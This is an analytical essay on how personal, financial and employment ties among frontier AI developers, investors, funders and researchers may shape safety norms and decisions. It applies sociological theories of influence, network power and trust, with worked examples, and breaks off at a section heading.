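# How developer networks and elite ties shape AI safety norms and decisions

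## Who is connected to whom, and which safety decisions are at stake

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. Governments regulate some of this work, but much of the rest depends on a few companies and the people around them. These people know one another unusually well. They have worked in the same offices, signed the same papers, taken money from the same donors and, in some cases, married each other. These ties probably affect how the companies behave, but it is hard to establish how much and through what channel.

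The frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models, are at the centre of the network. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Investors pay for the developers' chips and salaries. Some are venture capital firms, and others are technology companies, such as Amazon and Google, that also sell the developers computing power. Philanthropic funders pay for safety research with no obvious customer. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gives away part of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Academic researchers train future staff for the companies and publish alongside them. Outside evaluators, such as the Californian nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities.

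The same person can belong to several of these groups. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their academic work on neural networks, both invested in a new AI company in 2026, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

### The kinds of tie

Here, a tie means a lasting link between two people or organisations.

- Shared employment: John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to its rival Anthropic in 2024, and left after only five months for a third company, Thinking Machines Lab, as Sherwood News reported.
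- Joint papers: in 2017 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind were among the authors of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which trained a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.
- Investment: Amazon and Google will each own more than 5 per cent of Anthropic when it lists its shares, according to iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*. Google thus owns one frontier developer outright and a slice of another.
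- Board seats: Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and sits on the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* noted in October 2026.
- Grants: Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large grant for general support in 2017.

The connections also include family ties. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, later married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

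Two organizations can be connected without one having formal power over the other. For example, an investor may have no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of stock that carries no ordinary voting rights and is held mainly by "strategic business partners". These partners may still have influence, since a developer needs them as chip suppliers and customers, but evidence of that influence would have to come from something other than shareholder votes.

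### A shared ancestry

Most of the main companies trace back to two laboratories. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The Information's *OpenAI* dates the founding of OpenAI, the second laboratory, to 2015. It began as a nonprofit, and its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher from Google. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines more capable than people, helped motivate OpenAI's founding, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

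According to Palazzolo's organisation chart of the company, *Anthropic*, all seven of its co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started their own firm in January 2021. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that the founders disagreed with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, and that they also distrusted him personally, partly over a deal with Microsoft.

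Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, left that September (Axios, *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, 2025). In June 2024, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and the three called safety their "sole focus" (Fortune, 2024). Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with 20 former OpenAI employees and others from Meta, DeepMind and elsewhere. Liam Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, started Periodic Labs, which applies AI to materials science, with Ekin Dogus Cubuk of DeepMind (PYMNTS, *Former OpenAI Employees Launch Their Own Startups*).

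By February 2026, TechCrunch had listed at least 18 notable companies with founders from OpenAI, according to Blasting News' *OpenAI Mafia* (2026). That count slightly overstates the network's importance to AI safety, because only a handful of the companies, including Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and xAI, build advanced general models and so face the safety decisions that matter here. Of the others, one does accounting for start-ups and another engineers plants to absorb carbon.

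Google also tends to invest in companies that its former employees found or run, so it remains tied to them after they leave. Behnam Neyshabur, who co-led a team at Google DeepMind, now runs Mirendil, a laboratory that launched in June 2026. Google joined its billion-dollar funding round five months later, according to Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop, the company that Hinton and LeCun backed, in August 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in it.

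Some researchers also return to laboratories they left. *Battle for AI talent heats up* (Mint) reported that in January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, along with Sam Schoenholz of its founding team. A source cited by Mint attributed most of the departures to money, and Fortune (2026) noted that young laboratories cannot match the pay of the largest companies. A career move may therefore not reflect a person's convictions. Anthropic's founders appear to have left OpenAI over how to handle dangerous technology, but the researchers who returned there may have had no disagreement with anyone's safety policy.

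### Where the early safety staff came from

Many of the people who first worked on safety inside these companies came from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its founders ranked causes by how large, tractable and neglected the problem was. An AI that escapes human control ranked high because even a small chance of losing the whole future is an enormous expected loss. The rationalist community grew up online around the forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members are interested in reasoning well, and many of them worried about AI long before the subject was respectable.

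Concern about AI risk led people fairly directly to jobs in the field. Open Philanthropy grew out of a 2011 partnership between Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky ran, and it funded AI safety research on effective altruist grounds. Estimates cited by Hao put funding for such research in 2021 and 2022 at more than twice its average over the previous seven years. Meanwhile, she writes, people on the movements' forums urged one another to take jobs at the major laboratories, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, to steer them from inside. Recruits joined Anthropic and replenished the OpenAI safety group that Anthropic's founders had left. They brought terms such as "timelines", for how soon very capable AI will arrive, and "p(doom)", for the probability that it ends in catastrophe.

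Hao, a severe critic of effective altruism, describes it as insular and close to a cult. Her account is more credible because an article in Transformer, which is sympathetic to the aims of AI safety, also says that the movement funnelled talent and money into the early field and that it is inward-looking. When a survey asked 17 prominent safety experts about the community's mistakes, insularity was among their main complaints. Neither Hao nor Transformer gives a count, so the share of early safety staff who came through the movement remains uncertain. The label has also become a poor guide to who has ties to the movement. Many people in the technology industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, though Hao says they kept the friendships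 and the ideas.

If several companies hired safety staff from the same community, their safety teams would have thought alike from the first day, before anyone at one company had persuaded anyone at another.

### Norms and decisions

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what a responsible AI developer does, whether or not it is written down or enforced. For example, frontier developers are now expected to publish a safety framework, a policy specifying which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A decision is a specific act by particular people on a particular date, such as a company delaying a release or OpenAI's board removing Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

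A company can accept a norm without taking the decision it seems to call for. In 2026, people across the industry took up the idea of "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) examined the commitments in Anthropic's share filing. He concluded that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company, whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

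Norms and decisions also require different evidence. People reveal a norm by how they react when someone breaks it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. They evidently shared an idea of what Anthropic owed the world. Establishing whether the company then did anything differently would take evidence such as minutes, messages, testimony, and the order of events over a few days.

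Norms and decisions may also be controlled by different people. Thousands of employees can help to sustain a norm, but decisions at Anthropic will formally rest with a small group, since a trust elects most of the directors and the seven founders will cast 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A network could therefore be very good at spreading expectations but have little influence over decisions, or the reverse.

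### Influence, selection and shared circumstances

If records show that companies with many ties between them have similar safety policies, that does not establish that the ties caused the similarity. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) explain why in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, starting from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? You might jump because your friend's example inspired you (influence), because the two of you became friends through a love of jumping off things (selection), or because the bridge is collapsing and jumping is sensible for everyone on it (shared circumstances). Someone who sees only the two of you jumping cannot tell which explanation is right.

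Suppose a company called Northgate announces that outside evaluators will test its models before release. Six months later, another company, Southgate, announces almost the same rule. Between the two announcements, a senior safety researcher moved from Northgate to Southgate. She may have argued for the rule and won, which would be influence. Or Southgate's leaders may have already wanted this kind of rule and hired her because she agreed with them, which would be selection. It may also be that both companies saw a law requiring outside tests coming, in which case her move is a coincidence.

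The order of events is weaker evidence of influence than one would hope. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have forced both of them to give up running. Pat gains weight, and some months later so does Lee. The injuries account for both the friendship and the weight gain, and Lee's body was just slower to respond, but it looks as though Pat influenced Lee. Southgate may likewise have been heading for the same rule on its own, and adopted it later only because its legal department was slower.

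Shalizi and Thomas turn this into a general result. The convictions of a company's people, which nobody has recorded, shape its policy. They also shape ties, because like-minded people seek each other out. Northgate's earlier policy is then a clue to the convictions of its people and, given the tie, to convictions at Southgate, which predict Southgate's later policy. The two policies will correlate even if nobody at either company ever influenced anybody at the other. Controlling for Southgate's own earlier policy does not solve this problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. As long as convictions are unrecorded, data on ties and policies alone cannot isolate influence without strong further assumptions.

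The small number of companies makes things worse. Ogburn shows that *n* related observations carry only as much information about an average as *n* / (1 + *b*/σ²) independent ones, where σ² is the variance of each observation and *b* is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs, divided by *n*. If the policies of ten developers correlate with one another at 0.5, *b*/σ² is 9 × 0.5, or 4.5, and the ten provide about as much information as 1.8 independent developers, which is too little for a reliable statistical study.

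So the evidence has to come from closer in. For Northgate and Southgate, these are the things to look for:

- Internal drafts and messages. Influence becomes much more likely if they show the researcher proposing the rule to executives who had opposed it or never thought of it. Copied wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone at Southgate could have read Northgate's announcement without knowing a soul there.
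- What Southgate's leaders said before she arrived. If they were already on record in favour of outside testing, selection is the better bet.
- A company with similar people but no tie to Northgate. Shalizi and Thomas describe a comparison of this sort: if the unconnected company adopts the rule just as readily, the tie added little.
- A company that faces the same law but hires from a different crowd. If it adopts the rule in the same month, the law probably did the work.

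The best evidence would be a tie that formed for reasons unrelated to safety. If a researcher changes employer purely for the pay, and her new company's policy then shifts towards her old one's, the shift is hard to explain by selection. The moves between Thinking Machines and OpenAI may come close to this, though people seldom change jobs for only one reason.

All three explanations tend to appear together in real cases. Curi reports that OpenAI moved during 2026 from resisting state regulation to supporting some of it, including a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped push the company to change. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions to what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Other people close to the companies pointed to political backlash, which had made some regulation look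 inevitable and so worth shaping. Each account suits the people who give it, and all of them may be partly right. To tell how much the researchers contributed, we would need a record of what OpenAI's executives intended to do before the researchers objected.

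## Network position as a source of power

An investor with no vote, or an adviser whom everyone consults, can influence a decision without having any authority over it. One tradition in sociology explains this by position, arguing that some people have power, called network power, because their place in a web of ties lets them control resources, access, information or standards that others need. The main writers in the tradition mean quite different things by position, though, so anyone testing their ideas on AI companies would need different evidence for each.

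### A cohesive elite

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the biggest decisions in the United States had come to be made by the people at the top of the large corporations, the executive branch and the military. He thought their power came from their positions, and wrote that the hundred most powerful men in the country would be powerless if they were taken away from their institutions.

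Mills thought these people held together because they had similar upbringings and careers, their institutions wanted many of the same things, and they sometimes deliberately coordinated, though he didn't think their unity required a conspiracy. He placed at the core those who moved between the hierarchies, such as a general who joins a company's board, along with the corporate lawyers and investment bankers who worked as go-betweens. One of his examples was people moving between the Chase National Bank and the World Bank. John J. McCloy, a former president of the World Bank, became chairman of Chase in 1953, and his successor at the World Bank had come from Chase.

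Mills agreed with people who protested that these were honourable men, but he argued that being honourable means living up to a code, and that people take their codes from the circle whose opinion they care about. He discussed Charles Erwin Wilson, who went from running General Motors to running the Department of Defense. Mills called the sale of stock by such appointees a "purifying ritual", because their friends, training and interests stayed in the corporate world. The point applies fairly well to AI. A company can forbid a safety adviser to own its shares, but she may still have spent ten years among people who think building the technology is a good idea.

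Michael Useem's *The Inner Circle* (1984) narrowed the claim to business and gave it a clearer mechanism. Useem interviewed senior executives and directors in the United States and Britain, and found cohesion mainly among the minority who sat on the boards of several large companies at once. Their seats gave them what he called "business scan", a view of how many different firms were handling the same problem. They tended to speak for business as a whole, sometimes against the short-term interest of their own company, and governments sought them out as advisers. Mills attributed the elite's shared world-view to its members' backgrounds, while Useem attributed much of the inner circle's to what its members heard at meetings.

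Such circles are hard to enter, and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered an explanation in his essay "The Forms of Capital" (1986). He defined social capital as the resources a person can draw on through a lasting network of people who know and recognise one another. The amount depends on how many of them the person can mobilise and on how much money, knowledge and standing they have, so one rich friend may be worth more than fifty poor ones. People can convert one form of capital into another, but this takes work, much of it favours, dinners and introductions that look wasteful in purely financial terms. A grant might fund a researcher's papers, which might earn her a reputation and then an invitation to advise a company. Existing members also have a reason to control who joins, since each newcomer can change the value of membership.

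### Power as the other side's dependence

Lists of powerful people irritated the sociologist Richard Emerson. A person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so "X has power" is an empty statement until somebody specifies over whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship and set it equal to the other side's dependence:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

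B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants what A can provide and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of switching. Emerson deliberately gave only the direction of these effects and left the exact function to experiment.

Northgate, the imaginary AI company from the discussion of influence and selection, might buy its computing power from a single supplier. If Northgate's dependence on the supplier is 5 on a five-point scale, and the supplier's dependence on Northgate, a very large customer, is 4, the supplier has a power advantage of 1. Emerson defined the cohesion of a relationship as the average of the two dependences, here 4.5. If a second supplier offers the same chips and Northgate's dependence drops to 2, Northgate gains an advantage of 2, and cohesion falls to 3. The two companies have nearly equal power in the original arrangement,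 but neither is free, because, as Emerson insisted, even two parties in perfect balance can have profound control over each other.

He also defined power as a potential, the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. It becomes visible only when A demands something B does not want to do. Years of cordial dealings between a developer and its supplier are therefore almost no evidence of whether the supplier could have blocked or forced a safety measure.

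The weaker side can change the balance in four ways. Northgate could lose interest in training enormous models, or find another supplier. It could make the supplier value the relationship more, typically by giving it status, which is easy to give and which many people badly want. Or it could join with the other customers and bargain as one, as a trade union does, leaving the supplier without alternatives.

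Emerson built his theory of norms on that last possibility. He argued that a group norm is a demand all members make of each member, and that it has force because anyone who breaks it faces a coalition of the rest. He imagined a university dean who orders a professor to hand in his grades on time. The dean can enforce this because the rest of the faculty supports him. If he ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor instead.

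One way to judge the strength of a safety norm is to ask how much a developer would suffer if the others turned on it. Emerson noted that a group's most valued members are often those who need it least, because other groups want them too, and so they are the first to leave. If the leading AI developer needs its rivals' good opinion less than they need its participation, the norm will be weakest for that developer, where most people would want it to be strong. Groups try to keep such members by giving them prestige, and some of the public praise that companies receive for their safety policies may work this way.

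The weaker party can also change its own values until the demand is no longer painful to meet. Emerson called this cost reduction, and it does not change the imbalance of power. For example, a safety team that keeps losing arguments about release dates may come to feel that the dates were reasonable. Its members would then sincerely tell an interviewer that nobody had ever pressured them, which makes interviews hard to interpret.

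### Brokers and betweenness

A broker links groups that are otherwise poorly connected. Ronald Burt argued in *Structural Holes* (1992) that the broker's advantage comes from the gap between the groups. Ten friends who all know one another will mostly bring you the same news, while two friends from circles that never meet will bring you different news, and you will hear each circle's news before the other circle does. You can also play the two sides against each other, or decide what each learns about the other.

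Burt tested the idea on managers at a large American technology company. Men whose contacts were unconnected tended to get promoted earlier. Women and the most junior men did better by using a well-placed sponsor's network, so gaps between contacts helped only people whom others already took seriously. Ability may also explain both the promotions and the varied contacts, which is the same problem that Shalizi and Thomas described for influence generally.

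The usual measure of a broker's position is betweenness centrality, which the sociologist Linton Freeman introduced in 1977. For every pair of other people in the network, find the shortest chains of acquaintance between them and take the fraction that runs through the broker. Then add up the fractions:

betweenness of v = Σ σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t)

Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between people s and t, σ(s,t | v) is the number of those paths that pass through v, and the sum covers every pair that does not include v. Dividing by the number of pairs puts the score between 0 and 1.

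In a hypothetical network, two research groups have four members each. The members of each group all know one another, but nobody in one group knows anybody in the other. Mara, who belongs to neither, knows one person in each, Ada and Eve. The eight group members form 28 pairs. Twelve of those pairs are within a group and are connected without Mara. The other 16 have one member in each group, and every path between them goes through her. Her betweenness, the number of pairs she connects, is therefore 16, or 16/28 = 0.57 as a share of all pairs. Ada and Eve each have a betweenness of 15, because their colleagues can reach people outside the group only through them.

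Now Bea and Finn meet at a conference and become friends.

- Ada and Eve still have their shortest path through Mara, which counts as 1.
- Four pairs (Ada and Gita, Ada and Hugo, Carl and Eve, Dev and Eve) have two equally short paths, one through Mara and one through Bea and Finn. Each of these counts as ½, which makes 2.
- The other 11 pairs across the groups have a shorter path that avoids Mara.

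Mara's score falls from 16 to 3, or 0.11, while Bea's and Finn's each rise from 0 to 9, or 0.32. Mara still has all her ties and may not know that anything has changed.

Burt's own index, constraint, would also miss it. For each of a person's contacts, the index adds the share of her ties that she invests in that contact directly to the share that leads back to the same contact through mutual acquaintances, then squares the result. Her constraint is the sum of these squares, and a lower figure means more freedom to act as a broker. Mara divides her ties equally between Ada and Eve, who do not know each other, so her constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. It stays at 0.5 after Bea meets Finn because the calculation covers only ties among Mara's own contacts. If Ada and Eve had met instead, it would have risen to 0.72.

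Both a broker's position and the measurement of it can be fragile, since one missing friendship makes the difference between a score of 0.57 and one of 0.11. Researchers who calculate such scores from joint papers may miss important ties, because many people who talk every week have never written a paper together.

### Why the most central person does not always win

Betweenness measures how often a person stands between others in a network, but Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi showed that this position does not always bring an advantage. "The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks" (1983) reports their laboratory experiments, in which people bargained through computers for points worth money. The researchers controlled who could trade with whom, and each participant could complete a deal with only one partner per round.

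In the main network the profitable ties formed a chain of five people:

end – inner – middle – inner – end

The middle person is the most central by any ordinary standard. She lies between 4 of the 6 pairs of other people, for a betweenness of 0.67. Each inner person lies between 3 of 6, for a score of 0.50, and the people at the ends score 0. But the two inner people got the best terms, so centrality was not the same thing as power here. Their advantage grew over the rounds, and computer simulations of larger networks also gave results in line with Emerson's theory.

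Five people in a line, each trading with at most one neighbor per round, can make at most two deals, so somebody always goes without. Whenever the group makes two deals, both inner people are in them, and the person left out is the middle person or one of the ends. An inner person can fall back on the person at the end, who has nobody else to trade with. The middle person also has two possible partners, but both of them can turn to an end person instead, so she has to offer at least as good a price as the end person would.

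The result depends heavily on the rule of one deal per round. Sociologists call ties negatively connected if using one rules out using another, and positively connected if using one helps with the other. Ties used to share news are more or less positively connected, because Mara can tell Ada something and still tell Eve, and what she learns from Eve makes her more interesting to Ada. In that case, being in the middle can be an advantage.

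AI companies have both exclusive and non-exclusive ties. A researcher usually works for one developer at a time, and a chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's, but people can share ideas and gossip without giving them up. A network diagram that draws all these ties as identical lines shows very little about who can make whom do what. The experiments are also limited because their participants were strangers dividing small sums in a laboratory, with no friendships to protect and no need for a reference from each other in five years.

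### Standards that become costly to refuse

A standard can have power without anyone giving orders. David Grewal's *Network Power* (2008) uses the term "network power" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean the pull of shared standards such as a language, a system of measurement or a set of trade rules. A standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Eventually the alternatives fall out of use, and people who would have preferred one of them adopt the standard anyway. They choose freely in the sense that nobody forces them, but they no longer have an acceptable alternative.

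In Grewal's account, a standard is most powerful when newcomers can easily adopt it, people can't use it alongside a rival, and its users can't easily revise it. If officials and large customers learned to read safety reports in Northgate's format, other developers would be at a disadvantage if they used a different one, even a better one. Northgate might then influence companies where it had no contacts.

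Manuel Castells tried to combine several of these ideas in "A Network Theory of Power" (2011). He distinguished the power of insiders over people outside a network, the power of a network's standards, the power of some members over others, and the power to create networks. He considered the last the most important. It belongs to "programmers", who set a network's goals, and "switchers", who connect one network to another. He and Amelia Arsenault had earlier described the media owner Rupert Murdoch as a switcher between media, business and politics. In AI safety, a donor who decides that a new research field should focus on preventing catastrophes, and funds it accordingly, would be a programmer. The scheme provides a useful vocabulary, but I would not rely on it for predictions, since almost any influential person fits somewhere in it.

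The disagreements between these writers are easiest to see if one asks how to take the power away. For Mills, it would take leaders with different careers and institutions with different interests. For Emerson it might take only a second supplier. Burt's broker loses her advantage when the two groups start talking directly, and Grewal's standard loses its hold once people can use a rival alongside it. Some of the remedies even pull against each other. When a broker introduces her contacts, she gives up her own advantage but makes the circle more cohesive, which Mills and Bourdieu would count as a gain in power for the circle. (It may also make the members trust one another more, which is a different matter.)

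### Is any of this evidence of influence?

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that Mills had skipped the main step. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Dahl argued that the idea that "they" run everything is attractive partly because its defenders can put it in a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders turn out not to be in charge, defenders can claim that hidden leaders are behind them, and if those are not in charge either, that there are others further back.

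Dahl proposed a test for whether a supposed ruling group really rules. A researcher would define the group precisely, find a fair sample of important decisions on which it wanted something different from what other groups wanted, and check whether it regularly got its way. Dahl called it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, who had studied power in Atlanta, had seriously tried to examine a range of such cases.

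Mills minimally defined the power elite as those who decide national events, in so far as anyone does, which is close to true by definition. Even the sociologist William Domhoff, who is firmly on Mills's side, concedes that Mills in effect assumed the elite was powerful because its members ran such large organisations. Domhoff nevertheless defends the approach in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science* (2007). Researchers can seldom reconstruct a decision without archives or whistleblowers, he argues, and politicians have every reason to claim credit or obscure what happened. He would combine four indicators, each flawed in a different way: who ends up with the most of what people want, who holds the important posts, who wins particular disputes, and whom informed observers consider powerful.

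Domhoff's best evidence comes from studies of two cities, Atlanta and New Haven. The political scientist Clarence Stone went back to Atlanta and studied actual decisions, as Dahl had demanded. Domhoff regards Stone's conclusions as vindicating Hunter. Domhoff himself re-examined New Haven, which Dahl had used to argue that power was widely dispersed, by reanalysing interviews that Dahl had conducted and shared with him. He later used newly available papers of the mayor and a senior aide, and concluded that Yale University had played an even larger part in winning federal money for the city than he had thought.

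These are good replies to the charge that the study of elites cannot produce evidence. But Domhoff makes his case about New Haven with documents about who did what, which is the kind of evidence Dahl used. Wealth, positions and reputations help a researcher decide whose letters to read, but they are a much weaker substitute for the letters. A study of an AI company could start with a chart of ties, then look for cases in which the connected people and others wanted different things.

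Dahl's test has its own gap, however, because it looks only at decisions that people made. Mills had already written that when powerful people fail to act, that is itself an act and may matter more than what they decide. If nobody with a say in the decision proposes delaying a model, there is no vote on a delay, and a researcher who samples disputed decisions will find nothing. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed this point into a general criticism of Dahl, arguing that keeping a question off the agenda is also a use of power. I think they were right, but questions that nobody raised leave little evidence. To study them, a researcher would need at least a comparable company where somebody did raise the question, or a draft proposal that was dropped before it reached the people in charge.

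### Do connected people agree?

People with close professional ties often do not act together. Anthropic's founders had worked with Sam Altman at OpenAI, and they left to compete with him. Mills acknowledged that personal acquaintance does not imply a common policy, and Dahl distinguished a group's potential for control from its potential for unity. A group with enormous resources may get less done than a small group if its members cannot agree.

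Mills replied that elites quarrel about methods but share deeper interests. He may be right, but this reply can explain away any disagreement unless someone says in advance which questions the elite will agree on. For AI, one testable prediction is that executives who fight bitterly about safeguards will still agree that private companies should build the technology. Elite unity can also change over time. As Dandaneau (2006) recounts in *The Power Elite at 50*, the political scientist Alan Wolfe later argued that the alliance Mills described had loosened because global companies needed national elites less and the military's share of the American economy had shrunk.

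Disagreement weakens the rest of the account much less. Emerson's theory does not require people to agree. Even if Northgate's chief executive and its chip supplier loathe each other, Northgate will depend on the supplier just as much until it finds other chips. A broker may do best when the two sides disagree, and people often adopt standards they dislike.

### What to expect in AI safety decisions

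Suppose Southgate, Northgate's imaginary rival, is about to release a model, and several people want it to wait for more tests. If Emerson was right, each person's power over Southgate depends on what Southgate would lose by ignoring them.

An outside evaluator is in a weak position because it needs Southgate's permission to examine the model, and Southgate can probably find another evaluator or do without one. When a law or an important customer requires the evaluator's report, Southgate needs something that only an evaluator can provide. The evaluator's objections should then start to count, even if nobody at either organisation has changed their mind about safety.

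The chip supplier could stop the release, but it may not want to, because it makes money when Southgate uses more chips. A developer's dependence on its suppliers could therefore produce haste as easily as caution, and a lack of pressure for a delay doesn't show that the supplier is powerless. A case in which the supplier and the developer wanted different things would show more about the supplier's power.

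Researchers have more power when rivals are eager to hire them, and much more when they threaten to leave together. The dependence account therefore predicts that Southgate would be more likely to grant a board meeting to a hundred engineers with offers elsewhere than to a single safety researcher it could replace in a month, even if the engineers' arguments were worse. If staff objections succeeded just as often when jobs were scarce and people acted alone, that would count against the account.

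A broker would matter earlier, by telling Southgate's executives how Northgate had handled the same problem, perhaps months before anyone published it. Her influence should fade once the companies' safety teams start talking to each other directly. Southgate would adopt a testing standard once customers and officials expected it, whether or not Southgate had hired anyone from the company that invented the standard. Such a standard should therefore spread to both well-connected and isolated developers.

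If Mills was right, the executives' shared background would show up mainly in what they never discussed. People at Southgate and its rivals might argue about whether to wait two weeks or six, while all regarding a two-year delay as too odd to mention. This prediction is the hardest to check, because a fair test would need outsiders to sit in on discussions at one company and not at another.

Network position should make little difference when a small group has enough formal votes and needs nothing from its well-connected critics, now or later, because it can ignore them. If the group still gave way, dependence would be a poor explanation, and it would make more sense to ask whether its members trusted the critics or cared what they thought.

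## Dense ties as a source of trust

A chief executive who controls most of the votes may still delay a release because a former colleague tells her that the model isn't ready. He can't punish her, and she could easily find another adviser, but they worked together for eight years and she believes him. Another tradition in sociology deals with such cases. Its main writers argue that people with close, overlapping ties can trust one another and hold one another to account, which lets them do things together that strangers could not. This ability is called trust-based social capital.

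If these writers are right, an industry where everyone knows everyone might be unusually good at keeping safety promises but also, as some of them warned, at covering up for its members.

### Embeddedness

In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, Granovetter (1985) asked why ordinary business is not full of fraud, since self-interest does not rule it out. Some economists had answered that contracts, deferred pay and company hierarchies make cheating unprofitable. Granovetter replied that these arrangements substitute for trust without producing it, and give any rational person a reason to look for ways around them. Other economists appealed to a general morality. He agreed that some such morality exists, since otherwise nobody would hand a petrol station attendant a 20-dollar bill for five dollars' worth of petrol, but he saw a sign of its limits in the stations that demand exact change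 after dark.

His own answer was embeddedness, the idea that people make economic decisions within continuing relationships that shape what they do. Someone choosing a supplier would rather rely on a friend's dealings with him than on his general reputation, and would rather rely on her own dealings than on either, because she already has that information and knows it is accurate. A supplier who wants her future business also has a reason to behave, and after a few years the two may come to like each other, so that cheating would feel like a betrayal.

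Granovetter compared a burning theatre with a burning house. People in the theatre stampede because nobody can count on the others to walk out calmly, although everyone would be better off if they all did. Families escaping from a house do not trample one another. The same person might behave either way, depending on their ties to the other people in the building.

Granovetter's argument implies that an AI developer's leaders will judge a rival's safety promise mainly by what they know of the people who made it. If the heads of safety at two companies used to share an office, a phone call between them may count for more than forty pages of published policy. Two companies could therefore read the same promise very differently. Granovetter thought personal networks reach some parts of economic life and miss others. He expected both order and disorder, depending on the details, and did not claim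 that relying on personal ties always works out well.

### Closure and the diamond traders

When diamond merchants in New York negotiated a sale, the seller would hand the buyer a bag of stones to examine in private. The stones might be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the seller had no formal insurance against the buyer swapping a few for fakes. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) attributes this trust to the merchants' ties outside work. They were Jewish, lived in the same community in Brooklyn, went to the same synagogues and often married into one another's families. A merchant who stole would lose those ties as well as his business.

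Closure, Coleman's term for a network in which a person's contacts also know one another, makes this possible. If Ana deals with Ben and Chloe, who have never met, each can only punish her alone and may be too weak to do so. If Ben and Chloe know each other, they can refuse to deal with her together, or Chloe can reward Ben for punishing her. Coleman argued that a reputation cannot form without closure, because Ana's contacts never share what they know about her. In his account, the same gaps between contacts that give Burt's broker her advantage also let misconduct go unpunished.

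Coleman also thought it mattered that the merchants had several kinds of ties to one another. If a person's neighbour is also her colleague, she can use what he owes her as a neighbour to influence him at work. Two AI researchers might once have been flatmates, have written papers together and now work for rivals. If one misleads the other, all three relationships are at stake.

People can also use an organisation for purposes its founders never planned. Coleman's example was a social club for New York printers who operated monotype machines. Employers and printers began using it to fill jobs, and later a party that had lost power in the printers' union used it to keep its opposition going. A reading group on AI risk could likewise become a way to hire people or to organise them against their employer.

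Friendship has limits as a basis for a large trade, though. The Independent Institute's review of later work on diamonds by the legal scholar Barak Richman puts world retail sales at $72 billion a year and points out that the people involved live too far apart to rely on family ties or personal knowledge. Richman argues that they depend on private organisations that can threaten many merchants with sanctions. An industry body could do something similar for developers whose staff have never met by circulating the names of companies that broke safety promises.

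Coleman used the diamond merchants only as an illustration, and his statistics came from American schools. He estimated that, among pupils with otherwise average backgrounds, 22.6 per cent of those with one parent and four siblings dropped out, compared with 10.1 per cent of those with two parents and one sibling. He attributed the difference to adult attention. But how often pupils talked with their parents about personal matters made essentially no difference, and Coleman conceded that a study designed for the purpose would have been a better test. For companies, the case for closure rests mostly on theoretical argument.

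### When talk makes honesty pay

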